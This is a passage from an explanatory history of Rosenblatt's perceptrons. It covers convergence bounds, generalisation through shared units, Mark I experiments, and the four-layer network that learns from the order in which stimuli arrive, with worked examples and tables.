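### Is eventual success worth anything?

With on-off A-units and corrections of size one, values that start as whole numbers remain whole numbers. Since they also stay within a fixed distance of zero, the network can be in only finitely many states. Minsky and Papert therefore called it "vacuous" to cite a convergence theorem as assurance that a perceptron will eventually find a solution, because a finite machine could do that by trying every possible setting. The rule's value depends on how much faster it is than an exhaustive or random search.

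Rosenblatt's own proofs show that eventual success alone does not distinguish his error-correction rule from blind search. He proved that a network with finitely many states will also reach a solution, with probability 1, if a coin toss decides the direction of each correction, or even if every active connection changes by its own random amount. These results require only that a solution be reachable from the starting point and that nothing change after a correct response. He expected error correction to be the fastest of these methods and independent random changes the slowest, but he gave no rates.

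*Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* gives the bound on the number of corrections in a form that doesn't require scaling the solution to length 1. For any solution, let *L*² be the sum of its squared values, and let *s* be the size of the smallest sum it produces for any stimulus. The number of corrections is then at most *R*²*L*²/*s*².

Suppose a network has 1,000 A-units, each stimulus activates 100 of them, and there is a solution in which every value is +1 or −1. If the vote always goes the right way by at least 60 to 40, the margin *s* is 20 and the rule makes at most 100 × 1,000 / 400 = 250 corrections. If the closest vote is 51 to 49, the limit is 25,000. An exhaustive search might have to try about 10^301 assignments of +1 or −1 to the 1,000 connections, far more than either limit.

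More generally, if there are *N* A-units and some solution has whole-number weights no larger than *W* in magnitude, the rule needs at most *N*²*W*² corrections. For a given *N*, training can become extremely long only if every whole-number solution needs some very large weights, which happens when the margin is tiny.

This does happen, as an extension of Rosenblatt's example shows. The A-units and the stimuli are each numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each stimulus activates the A-unit with its own number and every lower-numbered A-unit of opposite parity. Even-numbered stimuli should get +1 and odd-numbered ones −1. The first two stimuli are Rosenblatt's S2 and S1. Ignoring signs, each new A-unit's value must exceed the sum of all earlier values of opposite sign, so the smallest possible values are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, where each value from the third onward is the sum of the previous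 two.

| A-units (and stimuli) | Largest value needed | Fewest possible corrections | Upper bound (*R*/γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 103 | 309 |
| 10 | 89 | 12,815 | 76,890 |
| 20 | 10,946 | about 194 million | about 2.1 billion |

The third column is the sum of the squares of the smallest possible values. Every correction moves *v* the same distance towards this smallest solution, so the rule cannot finish sooner if it starts from zero.

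Even here the rule easily beats a blind search, since there are about 10^87 ways to choose 20 whole numbers between −10,946 and 10,946. But the rule is still a terrible way to learn 20 stimuli, because each needs nearly ten million corrections on average. *Linear Separation and Learning* (Minsky and Papert, 1968) compares the perceptron with a machine that simply stores every stimulus. That machine needs to see each stimulus only once, but it cannot guess about stimuli it has not seen. The perceptron may find a compact summary, but it has to see the same stimuli many times. For parity, however, the values can take more storage than the list of figures they describe.

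The objection is therefore wrong if it means that error correction is no better than trying every setting, but it is right that the theorem alone guarantees very little. Minsky and Papert also reported geometric tasks for which training time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points on the retina. Training can take this long partly because the number of A-units can grow exponentially with the size of the retina and the weights they need can grow too.

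Minsky and Papert thought adjusting weights could be practical when the features suited the task, as in Arthur Samuel's checkers-playing program. They expected little from giving a hard problem to a large network whose features nobody had chosen for it. Rosenblatt's A-units were mostly wired at random, so researchers needed calculations and experiments to find out how well the units would handle ordinary shapes and letters.

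## Generalisation through shared units, and tests on the Mark I

A perceptron generalises when it gives the right response to a stimulus that was not in its training. A three-layer perceptron can do this only through shared A-units. A correction changes only the values of active A-units, so it affects the response to another stimulus only if that stimulus activates some of the same units. If two stimuli share many active A-units, training on one carries over strongly to the other, whether or not the trainer wants it to.

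### A matrix of shared units

Rosenblatt kept track of these effects with a square table called the G-matrix, which has a row and a column for every stimulus. The entry *gᵢⱼ*, a "generalization coefficient", is the amount by which the R-unit's sum for stimulus *i* changes when stimulus *j* receives one unit of reinforcement. Under the basic training rule, this is just the number of A-units that both stimuli activate. (Rosenblatt usually divided by the total number of A-units, which turns the counts into proportions.) Let *xⱼ* be the net reinforcement that stimulus *j* has received so far, with changes towards +1 counted as positive and changes towards −1 as negative. If all the values started at zero, the sum for stimulus *i* is

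*uᵢ = gᵢ₁x₁ + gᵢ₂x₂ + gᵢ₃x₃ + …*

or *u = Gx* in matrix notation.

For an example, take a retina with three rows and four columns, and give the network one A-unit for every pair of points, 66 in all. Each A-unit switches on only when both of its points are lit. There are three stimuli, each with five lit points:

- a T in the first three columns, made of the top row and the two points below its middle
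- the same T, one column to the right
- an X in the first three columns, made of the four corners and the centre

Five points contain ten pairs, so each stimulus activates ten A-units. The two Ts have two points in common and therefore one pair. The first T and the X have three points in common, which make three pairs. The G-matrix is:

| | T | Shifted T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 10 | 1 | 3 |
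| **Shifted T** | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| **X** | 3 | 1 | 10 |

By this measure the T is more like an X in the same place than like itself one column over. Suppose the trainer uses error correction and wants +1 for T and −1 for X. The sums develop as follows:

| Corrections so far | Sum for T | Sum for shifted T | Sum for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| T and X | 7 | 0 | −7 |
| T, X and shifted T | 8 | 10 | −6 |

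After two corrections the network classifies both training stimuli correctly by a wide margin, but the shifted T produces a sum of exactly zero, because the correction for the X cancelled what the correction for the T had added. The network can learn the shifted T with one more correction, but it has to be shown the shifted T first.

Small movements matter less for larger figures. If a solid square of 10 by 10 points moves sideways by one point, it still covers 90% of the same points and 81% of the same pairs. If it moves by five points, it covers half of the same points but only 25% of the same pairs. The overlap falls even faster for A-units that need three or more lit points, which makes similar figures easier to tell apart but weakens generalisation.

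Rosenblatt distinguished two kinds of similarity between objects. Objective similarity depends on how far one object must move or turn to become the other. Subjective similarity, for a given perceptron, depends on the A-units the objects share. The two should agree closely in a good model of perception, but in a three-layer perceptron they agree only over small movements. According to Block and colleagues, patterns are similar for such a network only to the extent that their sets of retinal points overlap, so it needs a large sample of each kind of pattern, covering all parts of the retina.

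Adding more layers of randomly wired, fixed A-units does not improve generalisation. R. D. Joseph analysed a special case in which all the connections between layers were inhibitory, and chose the number of connections to each layer that gave the best recognition. As he added layers, the sets of A-units activated by different stimuli became statistically independent. Two nearly identical stimuli then had no more A-units in common than two that did not overlap at all. This made every discrimination equally easy. The network did better than the three-layer one on difficult tasks, but not on telling horizontal bars from vertical ones, and it lost the ability to generalise.

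### Letters on the Mark I

The Mark I had a retina of 400 photoresistors in a 20-by-20 array, 512 A-units and 8 R-units. Each A-unit stored its value as the position of a potentiometer, a variable resistor turned by a small electric motor. Operators made the S-to-A connections by plugging wires into boards, following a pseudo-random list from an IBM 704 computer. According to Hay and colleagues, changing the wiring was costly and wore out the sockets, so operators could not do it often.

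Error correction on this machine was slow manual work. The operator presented a pattern, switched the machine to respond, noted which R-units were wrong and moved a switch for each one. A voltage then drove the motors of the active A-units that fed those R-units. The operator checked the response every few seconds and stopped the correction once it was right. Even at full voltage, a motor took about 16 minutes to turn its potentiometer once.

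John Hay, who ran the experiments, taught the machine to identify eight large block letters at random positions over much of the retina, once by stimulus control and once by error correction. This success is consistent with the failure on the shifted T, because this training included many positions and a large letter still overlaps its old position after a small shift.

The complete alphabet was harder. With one R-unit per letter, the machine could name only eight letters, so the experimenters used a code that gave each letter its own combination of outputs from five R-units, which allow 32 combinations. Each R-unit had its own group of A-units, so using five R-units instead of eight also increased the number of A-units for each from 64 to about 100. The choice of code made little difference for four letters, but on tasks near the machine's limit it could determine whether the machine succeeded.

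With this code the Mark I learned all 26 letters in a fixed position, which Rosenblatt considered about the limit of its capacity. When the experimenters tried to teach it two typefaces at once, performance peaked at about 85%. On tasks this difficult, moving a pattern from its learned position was likely to eliminate the correct response.

The 85% is a better result than it sounds, because a letter counts as correct only if every R-unit in its code is right. If five units make independent errors, each must be right about 97% of the time to get 85% of letters correct. The errors probably did not come from having too few adjustable weights. Two typefaces make 52 patterns, and by Cover's count 100 weights can handle about 200, if the patterns activate sufficiently varied sets of A-units. Similar letters in the same place activate similar sets, and the resulting small margins would have been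 hard for motors and potentiometers to maintain.

### Removing A-units

Block (1962), in *The Perceptron: A Model for Brain Functioning. I*, described a test on a perceptron with 240 A-units that had learned to tell E from X. The experimenters removed half of the A-units, then three quarters, then even more, and compared the perceptron's performance with the 50% expected from guessing. The test is a counterpart to Lashley's work on memory in the cortex.

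A perceptron should decline gradually under such damage, as a simple example shows. Suppose 100 active A-units have values of equal size, with 60 supporting the right response and 40 the wrong one. If a random half of them survive, the right response still has a majority about 97% of the time. If only a quarter survive, it has one about 88% of the time. A narrower majority is much easier to lose, so performance should suffer sooner on tasks with small margins. The overlap that makes training on one letter interfere with another therefore also limits how much damage the network can take.

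### Ships, aircraft and false alarms

The laboratory also tried the Mark I on tasks related to aerial photography. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported tests in which the machine had to respond to one target and ignore everything else. The patterns were always upright but could appear anywhere in the field of view.

| Target | Correct detections | False alarms |
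|---|---|---|
| X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X, among shapes, lines and dots | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle, among shapes, lines and dots | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Ship, on a background of lines or dots | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft inside a revetment (a protective embankment) | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

The perfect detection rate in the first row means little, because the machine also responded to E and O as if they were X on every trial. The early training seems to have covered only the target, and the G-matrix shows how that can lead to false responses to other shapes. In the small example, correcting T alone also made the sum for X positive. The errors in the third row also fit generalisation by overlap, since the square was the shape the machine most often mistook for a circle.

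Murray tried two remedies. First, he showed each pattern in four positions and combined the responses. In one experiment this cut false alarms for X from 27% to 3%, but for the circle it reduced detections from 12 of 12 to 4 of 6. Second, he trained the machine not to respond to a few of the non-targets. After this training, when two figures appeared together, detection of X fell from 93% to 65% and detection of the circle from 91% to 50%. Murray thought that more rounds of alternating training would have prevented most of this loss, since these early experiments had used only one round.

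Backgrounds reduced the machine's accuracy in some tests but not in others. It did fairly well with the ship. In another experiment, it learned to recognise a regular lattice of dots, like the tanks of an oil depot seen from above. It responded correctly in all 20 tests of the lattice alone and in all 20 with scattered dots behind it, but in only 20% of those with hatched lines behind it.

None of these images was a photograph. The retina registered only black and white, and its 20 by 20 points would have reduced an aerial photograph to what Murray called "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". The ship and the aircraft were silhouettes filled in from tracings, so a person had already separated each object from its surroundings.

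### What one small machine can show

Hay and colleagues described the Mark I as an experimental tool for studying "a limited class of perceptrons". It was useful because it showed that a physical network with largely random wiring and imprecise parts could learn to classify simple patterns, which theorems about ideal units could not have established with certainty.

The success rates are less informative. Many of Murray's figures rest on a dozen trials or fewer, and 10 correct responses out of 12 are compatible with a true rate between about 52% and 98%. The larger problem is that Rosenblatt's theory describes the typical behaviour of a class of randomly wired networks, and the Mark I, which people could seldom rewire, provided only a few samples from that class. Repeating the trials would not have solved this. Computer simulations were better suited to testing the theory because a program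 can generate a new network for every run.

It is also unclear how much the A-units contributed. If the 400 retinal points had been connected directly to the R-units, the network would have had a solution for every classification of the 26 letter patterns, as long as no pattern was an exact weighted sum of the others. This simpler machine could therefore probably have learned the fixed alphabet, so the experiment cannot show that the A-units helped. Testing that would have required comparing the two machines on the same patterns.

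Failures are just as hard to interpret, because poor performance on two typefaces could be due to the number of A-units, their particular wiring, the coarse retina, the motors or the three-layer design. A bigger machine might have fixed some of these problems, but tests at one size cannot show how the required number of A-units and training examples grows with the size of the retina. Minsky and Papert later judged that such machines did well on very simple problems but that their performance deteriorated rapidly as the tasks got harder.

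### Rosenblatt's own list of deficiencies

Rosenblatt himself listed five serious weaknesses of three-layer perceptrons in *Principles of Neurodynamics*. The network may have to be excessively large, it may take too long to learn, and it may depend too much on an outside teacher. It also generalises too weakly and is poor at separating the essential parts of a complex scene.

Rosenblatt's example of weak generalisation was a perceptron that has learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its retina but cannot do so in the lower half until someone trains it there as well. He blamed most of the excessive learning time on weak generalisation, because a network that generalised well would need only a few examples of each class.

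He made the same point using the example of a digital computer. A sufficiently large perceptron could learn to reproduce the computer's output for every possible program, but if the trainer left out one program among trillions, the perceptron would probably get that one wrong, because it would have learned the computer's outputs without learning its logic. Likewise, a perceptron could learn checkers only by learning a response to every conceivable position, whereas a person can learn the rules.

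The excessive size came mainly from the inability to separate parts, as in Rosenblatt's example of adding a million digits. He noted that, similarly, a sentence is much easier to recognise for someone who can break it into words, and a scene for someone who can pick out its objects and their relations. Murray also named the separation of figures from each other and from their backgrounds as a major unsolved problem.

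The perceptron's dependence on a teacher was a problem for it as a brain model. Since spontaneous learning seldom worked, something outside the network had to know the right answers already. In an animal, this teacher would have to be a kind of "homunculus" inside the same body. With correction in a random direction, the teacher has to signal only "hold steady" or "change", but learning is far slower. Rosenblatt thought this method might become practical if a response to one member of a class would spread to all the others.

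He believed that networks with additional layers or cross-coupling could generalise in this way if their connections adapted to an environment where objects stay in view and move, instead of appearing in isolated flashes. He expected such networks to also ease the problems of size, learning time and dependence on a teacher. He called the separation of a scene into parts "the least understood of the current problems" and suspected that it would require feedback from later layers to earlier ones.

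## The four-layer perceptron of Block, Knight and Rosenblatt

A three-layer perceptron generalises only between stimuli that already share A-units, and adding layers of fixed, randomly wired A-units does not help. Block, Knight and Rosenblatt therefore let the connections between two layers of A-units change, and in January 1962 they published an analysis of what such a network would learn.

Block, Knight and Rosenblatt did not expect the extra layer to make new responses possible. As Rosenblatt (1961) had pointed out in the report version of his book, a three-layer perceptron can already learn any response to any stimulus, so another layer could only make the learning more efficient. The new network would gain this efficiency from the way objects stay in view and move, which makes two views of the same object more likely to follow each other than views of two different objects. A network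 that comes to treat successive stimuli as alike will therefore often group views of the same object correctly, without anyone labeling the objects.

### The network

The S-units feed a first layer of A-units, called A′, through fixed connections, as in an elementary perceptron. A second layer, A″, has the same number of units, each with threshold θ. Two kinds of connection run from A′ to A″:

- Each A′ unit has a fixed connection to one partner in A″. Its value is θ, so an active A′ unit always switches its partner on.
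- Each A′ unit also has a variable connection to every A″ unit. All of these start at zero.

At first, then, A″ copies A′. A variable connection grows by η whenever its A′ unit fires and its A″ unit fires one step later, when the next stimulus is on the retina. It also loses a fraction δ of its value at every step. (Both amounts are proportional to the time between stimuli, which the formulas below take as one unit.) The A″ units feed the R-units, and the trainer can adjust the connections between them by error correction or any other usual method. The connections from A′ to A″ receive no label or error, and the experimenter influences them only by choosing which stimuli to show and in what order.

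When one stimulus often comes just before another, the A′ units of the earlier stimulus fire just before the A″ units of the later one. The connections between these two groups strengthen until the earlier stimulus can activate the later one's A″ units by itself. The two stimuli then share A″ units even if they have no retinal points in common, and whatever the R-unit learns about one carries over to the other.

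The fixed connections start this process. Without them, no A″ unit would ever fire, and the variable connections would stay at zero. Rosenblatt noted that the exact pairing only simplified the analysis, and that a fixed connection from a randomly chosen A′ unit would work equally well.

### Where the connections settle

To predict the outcome, consider a single A″ unit. Let *φₖ* be 1 if the unit switches on for stimulus *k* and 0 otherwise. Let *γᵢ* be the total input the unit receives through the variable connections when stimulus *i* is on the retina. The unit switches on for stimulus *i* if its partner is active or if *γᵢ* is at least θ.

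Now suppose stimulus *j* appears and stimulus *k* follows it.

1. If the A″ unit is on for *k*, every A′ unit that responded to *j* strengthens its connection to the A″ unit by η.
2. This changes the input under stimulus *i* only through A′ units that respond to both *i* and *j*. If there are *nᵢⱼ* of these, *γᵢ* rises by *ηnᵢⱼφₖ*.
3. Decay lowers *γᵢ* by *δγᵢ*.

Let *fⱼₖ* be the fraction of all transitions that go from *j* to *k*. Over a long sequence, growth and decay balance when

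*γᵢ = (η/δ) × Σ nᵢⱼ fⱼₖ φₖ*

where the sum runs over every pair of stimuli *j* and *k*. This is the equilibrium equation. It contains only the ratio of η to δ, so making both smaller slows the learning down without changing the state it leads to.

The equation can have several solutions because *φₖ* depends on *γₖ*, the quantity to be solved for. A unit might stay on for a stimulus because of connections that last only while it stays on. Block and colleagues found the relevant solution by iteration. They started with every *γ* at zero, so that the unit responded only to the stimuli that activate its partner. They then put these responses into the right-hand side, calculated the new *γ* values, checked whether any more of them had reached θ, and repeated the process.

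No term on the right is negative, so switching the unit on for another stimulus cannot lower any *γ* value. The iteration therefore never switches the unit off for a stimulus once it has switched it on. Each step adds at least one of the *n* stimuli to those the unit responds to, until a step adds none and the iteration has found a solution. This takes at most *n* steps.

The result is also the smallest solution. The iteration starts at zero, every solution has *γ* values of at least zero, and larger *γ* values never make the right-hand side smaller, so the iterated values can never exceed those of any solution. Block and colleagues then treated time as continuous and proved that the *γ* values in the network rise steadily from zero towards this smallest solution.

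Rosenblatt's book has a small example with ten A′ units and three stimuli. S1 activates three of the units, S2 four and S3 six. S1 shares one unit with each of the other stimuli, and S2 and S3 share three. The sequence S1 S2 S2 S1 S2 S3 S1 S3 S1 S2 repeats indefinitely, and η/δ and θ are both 1.

One A″ unit has a partner that responds only to S1. S2 and S3 each come before S1 in two of every ten transitions, and each shares one A′ unit with S1, so *γ₁* = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The same calculation gives *γ₂* = 1.4 and *γ₃* = 1.8. Both are above the threshold, so the unit now responds to all three stimuli, and a second pass adds nothing. Repeating this for the other units shows that S1 and S2, which often follow each other, end up activating exactly the same six A″ units. S3 activates those six and three more.

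### Program I: classes that exist only in the order

Block and colleagues applied the equation to two training programs. In program I, the stimuli belong to two classes, X and Y, which appear equally often. The next stimulus comes from the same class as the present one with probability *p*, and every member of a class is equally likely. Each stimulus activates *q* + *s* A′ units, and any two stimuli share *q* of them, whether or not they belong to the same class. Overlap on the retina therefore does not indicate which class a stimulus belongs to. The experimenter can assign stimuli to the classes arbitrarily, and only the order of presentation distinguishes the classes.

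Let X have *K* members and, to keep the arithmetic symmetrical, let Y have *K* as well. For a stimulus in X, the equilibrium equation has two parts:

- Each member of X for which the A″ unit is on adds (η/2δ) × (*sp* + *qK*)/*K*² to its input.
- All the members of Y together add at most (η/2δ) × (*s*(1 − *p*) + *qK*)/*K*.

If a single member of X is enough to reach the threshold, every stimulus in X comes to activate all the A″ units that any member of X activated at the start. If the whole of Y together is not enough, no stimulus in X picks up a unit that responded only to members of Y. Both things happen when

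*K*²/(*sp* + *qK*) ≤ η/2δθ < *K*/(*s*(1 − *p*) + *qK*)

This range exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which requires

*p* > [*Ks* + *qK*(*K* − 1)] / [*s*(*K* + 1)]

Since *p* cannot be more than 1, it also requires *s* > *qK*(*K* − 1).

With *K* = 2, *q* = 1, *s* = 10 and *p* = 0.9, *s* must exceed 2 and *p* must exceed 22/30 (about 0.73), and both do. The ratio η/2δθ must lie between 4/11 (about 0.36) and 2/3, so 0.5 is suitable.

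Consider an A″ unit whose partner responds only to X1. When X2 appears, the unit receives 0.5 × 11/4 = 1.375 times its threshold and switches on. It is now on for both members of X, and each of them adds 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 thresholds to its input when a member of Y appears. The total of 0.75 is too little, so the unit stays off for Y. If each common A′ unit belongs to just one pair of stimuli, the whole network changes as follows:

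| A″ units | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activated by each stimulus | 11 | 21 |
| In common with the other member of the class | 1 | 21 |
| In common with a member of the other class | 1 | 4 |

If the trainer now reinforces X1 once towards +1 and Y1 once towards −1, the sum for X2, which the trainer has not reinforced, is 21 − 4 = 17, and the sum for Y2 is −17. In the original network both sums would have been 1 − 1 = 0.

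The ratio of growth to decay can be neither too low nor too high. At η/2δθ = 0.3, a unit that responds only to X1 receives 0.825 times its threshold when X2 appears, so it never joins the class. At 0.7, the two members of X together supply 1.05 times the threshold when a member of Y appears. The classes then merge, and every stimulus activates all the units that any stimulus ever activated.

Even the R-unit may be able to learn without a teacher. Spontaneous learning had generally failed in three-layer perceptrons, but after program I the first response to one member of a class extends immediately to all the others. The other class gets the opposite response if the two classes share few enough A″ units and the values change by the gamma system, which keeps their sum constant.

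### Larger classes

The conditions become much harder to meet as the classes grow. With *q* = 1 and *s* = 10, a class of three requires *p* to be above 0.9, and a class of four is impossible whatever the order of the stimuli. More generally:

| Members per class (*K*) | *s*/*q* must exceed | *p* must exceed, even if *q* = 0 | Average run in one class must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 3 stimuli |
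| 5 | 20 | 0.833 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.909 | 11 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.990 | 101 |

The last column follows from the one before it, because the sequence shows an average of 1/(1 − *p*) stimuli from one class before switching to the other. This average has to be larger than the number of stimuli in the class.

Block and colleagues suggested that the machine could learn to group the letters of the alphabet in this way, with each letter appearing in many typefaces and positions. On a retina of any appreciable size, each class would have hundreds of members. They remarked that raising the thresholds of the A′ units can make *q*/*s* as small as desired. But with higher thresholds, fewer A′ units respond to each stimulus, so the network would presumably have to be much larger.

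These conditions guarantee a perfect result, in which all the members of a class activate identical sets of units. Rosenblatt pointed out that looser conditions can still give useful generalisation. The conditions also assume the worst case, where members of a class are no more alike than other stimuli. If they have *r* extra A′ units in common, the same derivation puts *s* + *Kr* in place of *s*. It is then enough for two members of a class to have *K* times as many units in common as two stimuli from different classes. Large classes are therefore easiest to form when their members already overlap, which is also when a three-layer perceptron least needs the extra layer.

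### Program II: from one side of the retina to the other

In program I, the network has to see every stimulus many times. Program II tests whether it can also generalise to stimuli it has never seen. The experimenter shows a randomly chosen blob in the left half of the retina, then the same blob in the corresponding place on the right, and repeats this with other randomly chosen blobs. The program uses *K* blobs in total and no letters.

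By the earlier argument, each blob on the left comes to activate the A″ units of its copy on the right. Suppose an A then appears on the left for the first time, and it shares *q* + *r* A′ units with blob 1 but only *q* with each of the other blobs. It sends a strong signal to the A″ units of blob 1's copy. If η(*q* + *r*)/2*K*δ is at least θ, the A activates them along with its own A″ units.

The trainer teaches the perceptron to respond +1 to the A on the left and −1 to a B on the left that mainly overlaps blob 2. Both corrections also change the values of units that belong to the blobs' copies on the right. When the A appears on the right, it shares *q* + *r* units with the copy of blob 1, whose values have gone up, and only *q* with the copy of blob 2, whose values have gone down. For *q* = 1 and *r* = 20, a single reinforcement of each letter gives the shifted A a sum of about (1 + 21)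 − (1 + 1) = 20, so the perceptron responds +1 to the A on the right as well. The same happens if the trainer teaches the letters on the right and tests them on the left.

The network relates a letter on one side to the same letter on the other through a blob that the letter resembles. It therefore needs blobs that cover the relevant shapes, and it has not learned the general idea of a shift. Two letters that overlap all the blobs to the same degree would activate the same units on the other side, so Rosenblatt claimed success only for letters that overlap the blobs differently.

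This also explains why the blobs have to be solid. Random "pepper and salt" dots all overlap a given letter about equally, which makes *r* too small compared with *q*. On an infinite retina the differences would disappear, and the network would not generalise between random dot patterns.

The required difference is large even for blobs. Suppose no A-unit responds to more than μ of the *K* blobs, and each letter has one blob that it matches best. For the letter to activate the units of that blob's copy while the shifted letter activates no extra units, the analysis requires

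*r* > *qK*(*K* + μ − 1)/(*K* − μ)

With *q* = 1 and μ = 2, *r* has to exceed 13.75 for ten blobs and 103 for a hundred. Covering more shapes requires more blobs, and each added blob raises the standard for a match.

Block and colleagues found that the one-way effect could be used to detect which way an object is moving. A letter that jumps from left to right activates many A″ units first and fewer afterwards, while one that jumps from right to left does the opposite. The network could use this difference if the connections to the R-units had suitable delays. Training in both directions removes the difference and lets the network generalise the letters both ways.

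### A calculated test

The 1962 paper contains no experiments, and for program II Rosenblatt wrote in his book that "quantitative studies of actual cases are not yet complete". He did use the equations to calculate one instructive case, in which succession in time competes with overlap on the retina. S1 and S3 cover some of the same retinal points, as do S2 and S4. But S1 alternates with S2 for ten presentations, and then S3 alternates with S4 for ten. The table gives the share of all A″ units that respond to both members of a pair, where *N* is the number of A′ units:

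| *N*η/δ | S1 and S2 (successive) | S1 and S3 (overlapping) | S1 and S4 (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 3.4% | 0 |
| 77.0 to 88.9 | 7.0% | 3.4% | 0 |
| 88.9 to 166.6 | 14.0% | 3.4% | 0 |
| Above 166.6 | 28.0% | 3.4% | 28.0% |

In the middle two rows, succession easily outweighs overlap. The useful range is narrow, with an upper end only about 2.2 times its lower end. Above this range, S1 becomes as closely linked to S4 as to S2, although S1 comes right after S4 only once in every twenty transitions.

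Rosenblatt repeated the calculation for a network without the paired connections, in which the units that learn receive their own fixed connections from the retina. Its useful range was much wider, from 38.5 to about 235. He also thought it more biologically plausible, because it did not need special one-to-one connections.

### Does a random sequence upset the result?

The equilibrium equation uses long-run frequencies, which a random sequence only approximates. After the paper came out, several readers objected that the proof did not cover random sequences. Some thought the network would never settle. They argued, as Rosenblatt reported in a 1963 editor's note, that a "disruptive" run of stimuli long enough to force the network out of its steady state will eventually occur.

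Rosenblatt suspected that a weaker result was still true and asked Kesten to prove it. Kesten assumed that the probability of each stimulus depends only on the previous stimulus, as it does in program I. He divided the sequence into long blocks. Within a block, transitions are very likely to occur at close to their long-run frequencies, so the connections change almost as the differential equation predicts. Kesten then calculated how far the small errors from successive blocks could accumulate.

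He concluded that, at any given time, the state of the network is as close as desired to the predicted state, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the interval between stimuli is short enough. Growth and decay at each step are proportional to this interval, so with a shorter interval each stimulus changes the connections less and the network needs more stimuli to reach the same point.

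The critics were right that a disruptive run will eventually occur, but the theorem supports the analysis by showing that, at any particular moment, such a run is unlikely to have just happened. Kesten also warned that the constants in his bound grow quickly with the number of stimuli, so the bound is of little use for a large and varied environment.

His proof required one change to the model, replacing units that switch fully on at a threshold with units whose output rises smoothly with their input. Rosenblatt welcomed this as more realistic, because the firing rates of real neurons also rise gradually. The curve can also steepen towards a sharp threshold as the interval between stimuli shrinks, as long as the curve does not steepen too fast.

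In the preface to the same volume, Rosenblatt listed a report on simulations of adaptive four-layer perceptrons as in preparation. By 1971, when Cornell's Cognitive Systems Research Program issued its *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*, the group had simulated multi-layer perceptrons and many other kinds. But Rosenblatt thought the most important theoretical contribution was probably a different model, a memory network for sequences of patterns.

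### Succession in place of a task

The four-layer perceptron shows that inner connections can adapt usefully without an error signal. But they adapt according to which stimuli follow one another, and this may have little to do with what the trainer wants the network to learn.

In the example of program I, X1 and X2 each began with eight A″ units that responded to nothing else, so the R-unit could easily have learned to tell them apart. After the training they activate the same 21 units, and no setting of the connections from A″ to the R-unit can distinguish them. If X1 and X2 are the same letter in two positions, this helps the R-unit name the letter but prevents it from reporting the position. The learning rule cannot adapt the connections from A′ to A″ to the task, because the R-unit's mistakes have no effect on them.

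The rule also cannot make an A″ unit stop responding to a stimulus, because the variable connections are never negative and an active A′ unit always switches on its partner. Training can only add to the stimuli that the A″ unit responds to. A unit that responds to none of the stimuli at the start stays silent throughout. Training also cannot separate two stimuli that activate the same A′ units from the beginning.

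Block and colleagues called the network "self-organizing" because the experimenter does not label the stimuli. For program I this is true only in a narrow sense, because someone who arranges the stimuli in runs by class must already know the classes, and the network receives that information through the order. The claim is much stronger for program II and for natural vision, where the movement of objects provides the order. Even there, the eye often moves from one object to another, so succession will link some things that merely occur together.

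### Later work on learning from succession

A rule that makes things more alike can end up making everything alike. The four-layer perceptron avoids this only if η/δ is chosen carefully, and later researchers looked for more reliable safeguards. In *Cognitron*, Fukushima (1975) grouped the perceptron's variable connections with others that strengthen when the units at both ends are active. He doubted that a network with many layers of only such connections would organise itself well without very sophisticated initial wiring. In his own network, a connection strengthens only if no unit near the receiving one is firing more strongly, which keeps neighbouring units from all learning the same thing.

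Fukushima's rule does not use the order of the stimuli. The idea of using their order returned in 1991 in Foldiak's *Learning invariance from transformation sequences*. His network received sequences of shifting patterns and learned to respond to the patterns regardless of their position on the retina. He suggested that certain cells in the visual cortex might become tolerant of shifts in a similar way.

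*Improving VisNet for Object Recognition* (2025) describes a learning rule for the vision model VisNet that combines the sending unit's present activity with a running average of the receiving unit's recent activity. The 1962 rule did nearly the reverse, pairing the sending unit's past activity with the receiving unit's present activity. In VisNet, a later view comes to activate the units of an earlier one, whereas in the four-layer perceptron the earlier stimulus comes to activate the units of the later one.

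Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, applied the principle to about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. They trained a network to give similar internal descriptions to frames that were close together in time, using only the area around the wearer's actual or predicted point of gaze. The training also pushed the descriptions of other frames apart, so that they would not all become alike. They compared one version of this network with a network that saw whole frames and did not learn from succession. Accuracy at recognising individual objects from different angles rose from 64.5% to 80.1%, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming object categories, hardly changed (49.5% and 49.6%). Learning that successive views belong together would be expected to improve recognition of rotated objects,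 but this comparison cannot separate the effect of succession from that of following the gaze.

The closest modern counterpart to program I is Wiest's *Temporal Regularized Learning* (2026). The stimuli were handwritten digits, shown in runs of 16 images of the same digit. As in 1962, the labels determined the order of the images but were not used to change the inner connections. The learning rule made each layer's response to an image resemble its response to the previous one, while extra terms kept the units' activity varied and reduced duplication between them. Wiest found that without these terms the network collapsed or became unstable.

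A simple classifier that used the two trained layers identified 96.5% of new digits correctly, and shuffling the stream lowered the accuracy. But the classifier reached 95.1% with random, untrained layers of the same size, so learning from succession added little to what fixed random units could do on this task. Wiest also trained the network towards the same goal, still without labels, but let error signals pass back through both layers. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, about the same as for a network trained with labels.

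## Assigning error to the middle layer

The four-layer perceptron adapts its inner connections to the order of the stimuli, regardless of the network's mistakes. Rosenblatt also tried to train inner connections more directly, using output errors to correct the connections from the S-units to the A-units. He developed this method for the three-layer perceptron in a chapter of *Principles of Neurodynamics*.

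To correct a unit's incoming connections, a training rule needs the unit's required state, on or off. For an R-unit, the trainer supplies this information, and the error is the required response minus the actual one. Nobody supplies the required state of an A-unit. If a perceptron responds −1 to a T that belongs in the positive class, the R-unit was wrong, but an A-unit that switched on for the T may have been helping. Rosenblatt could say in advance only that each A-unit should be in some state that helps the network learn the classification.

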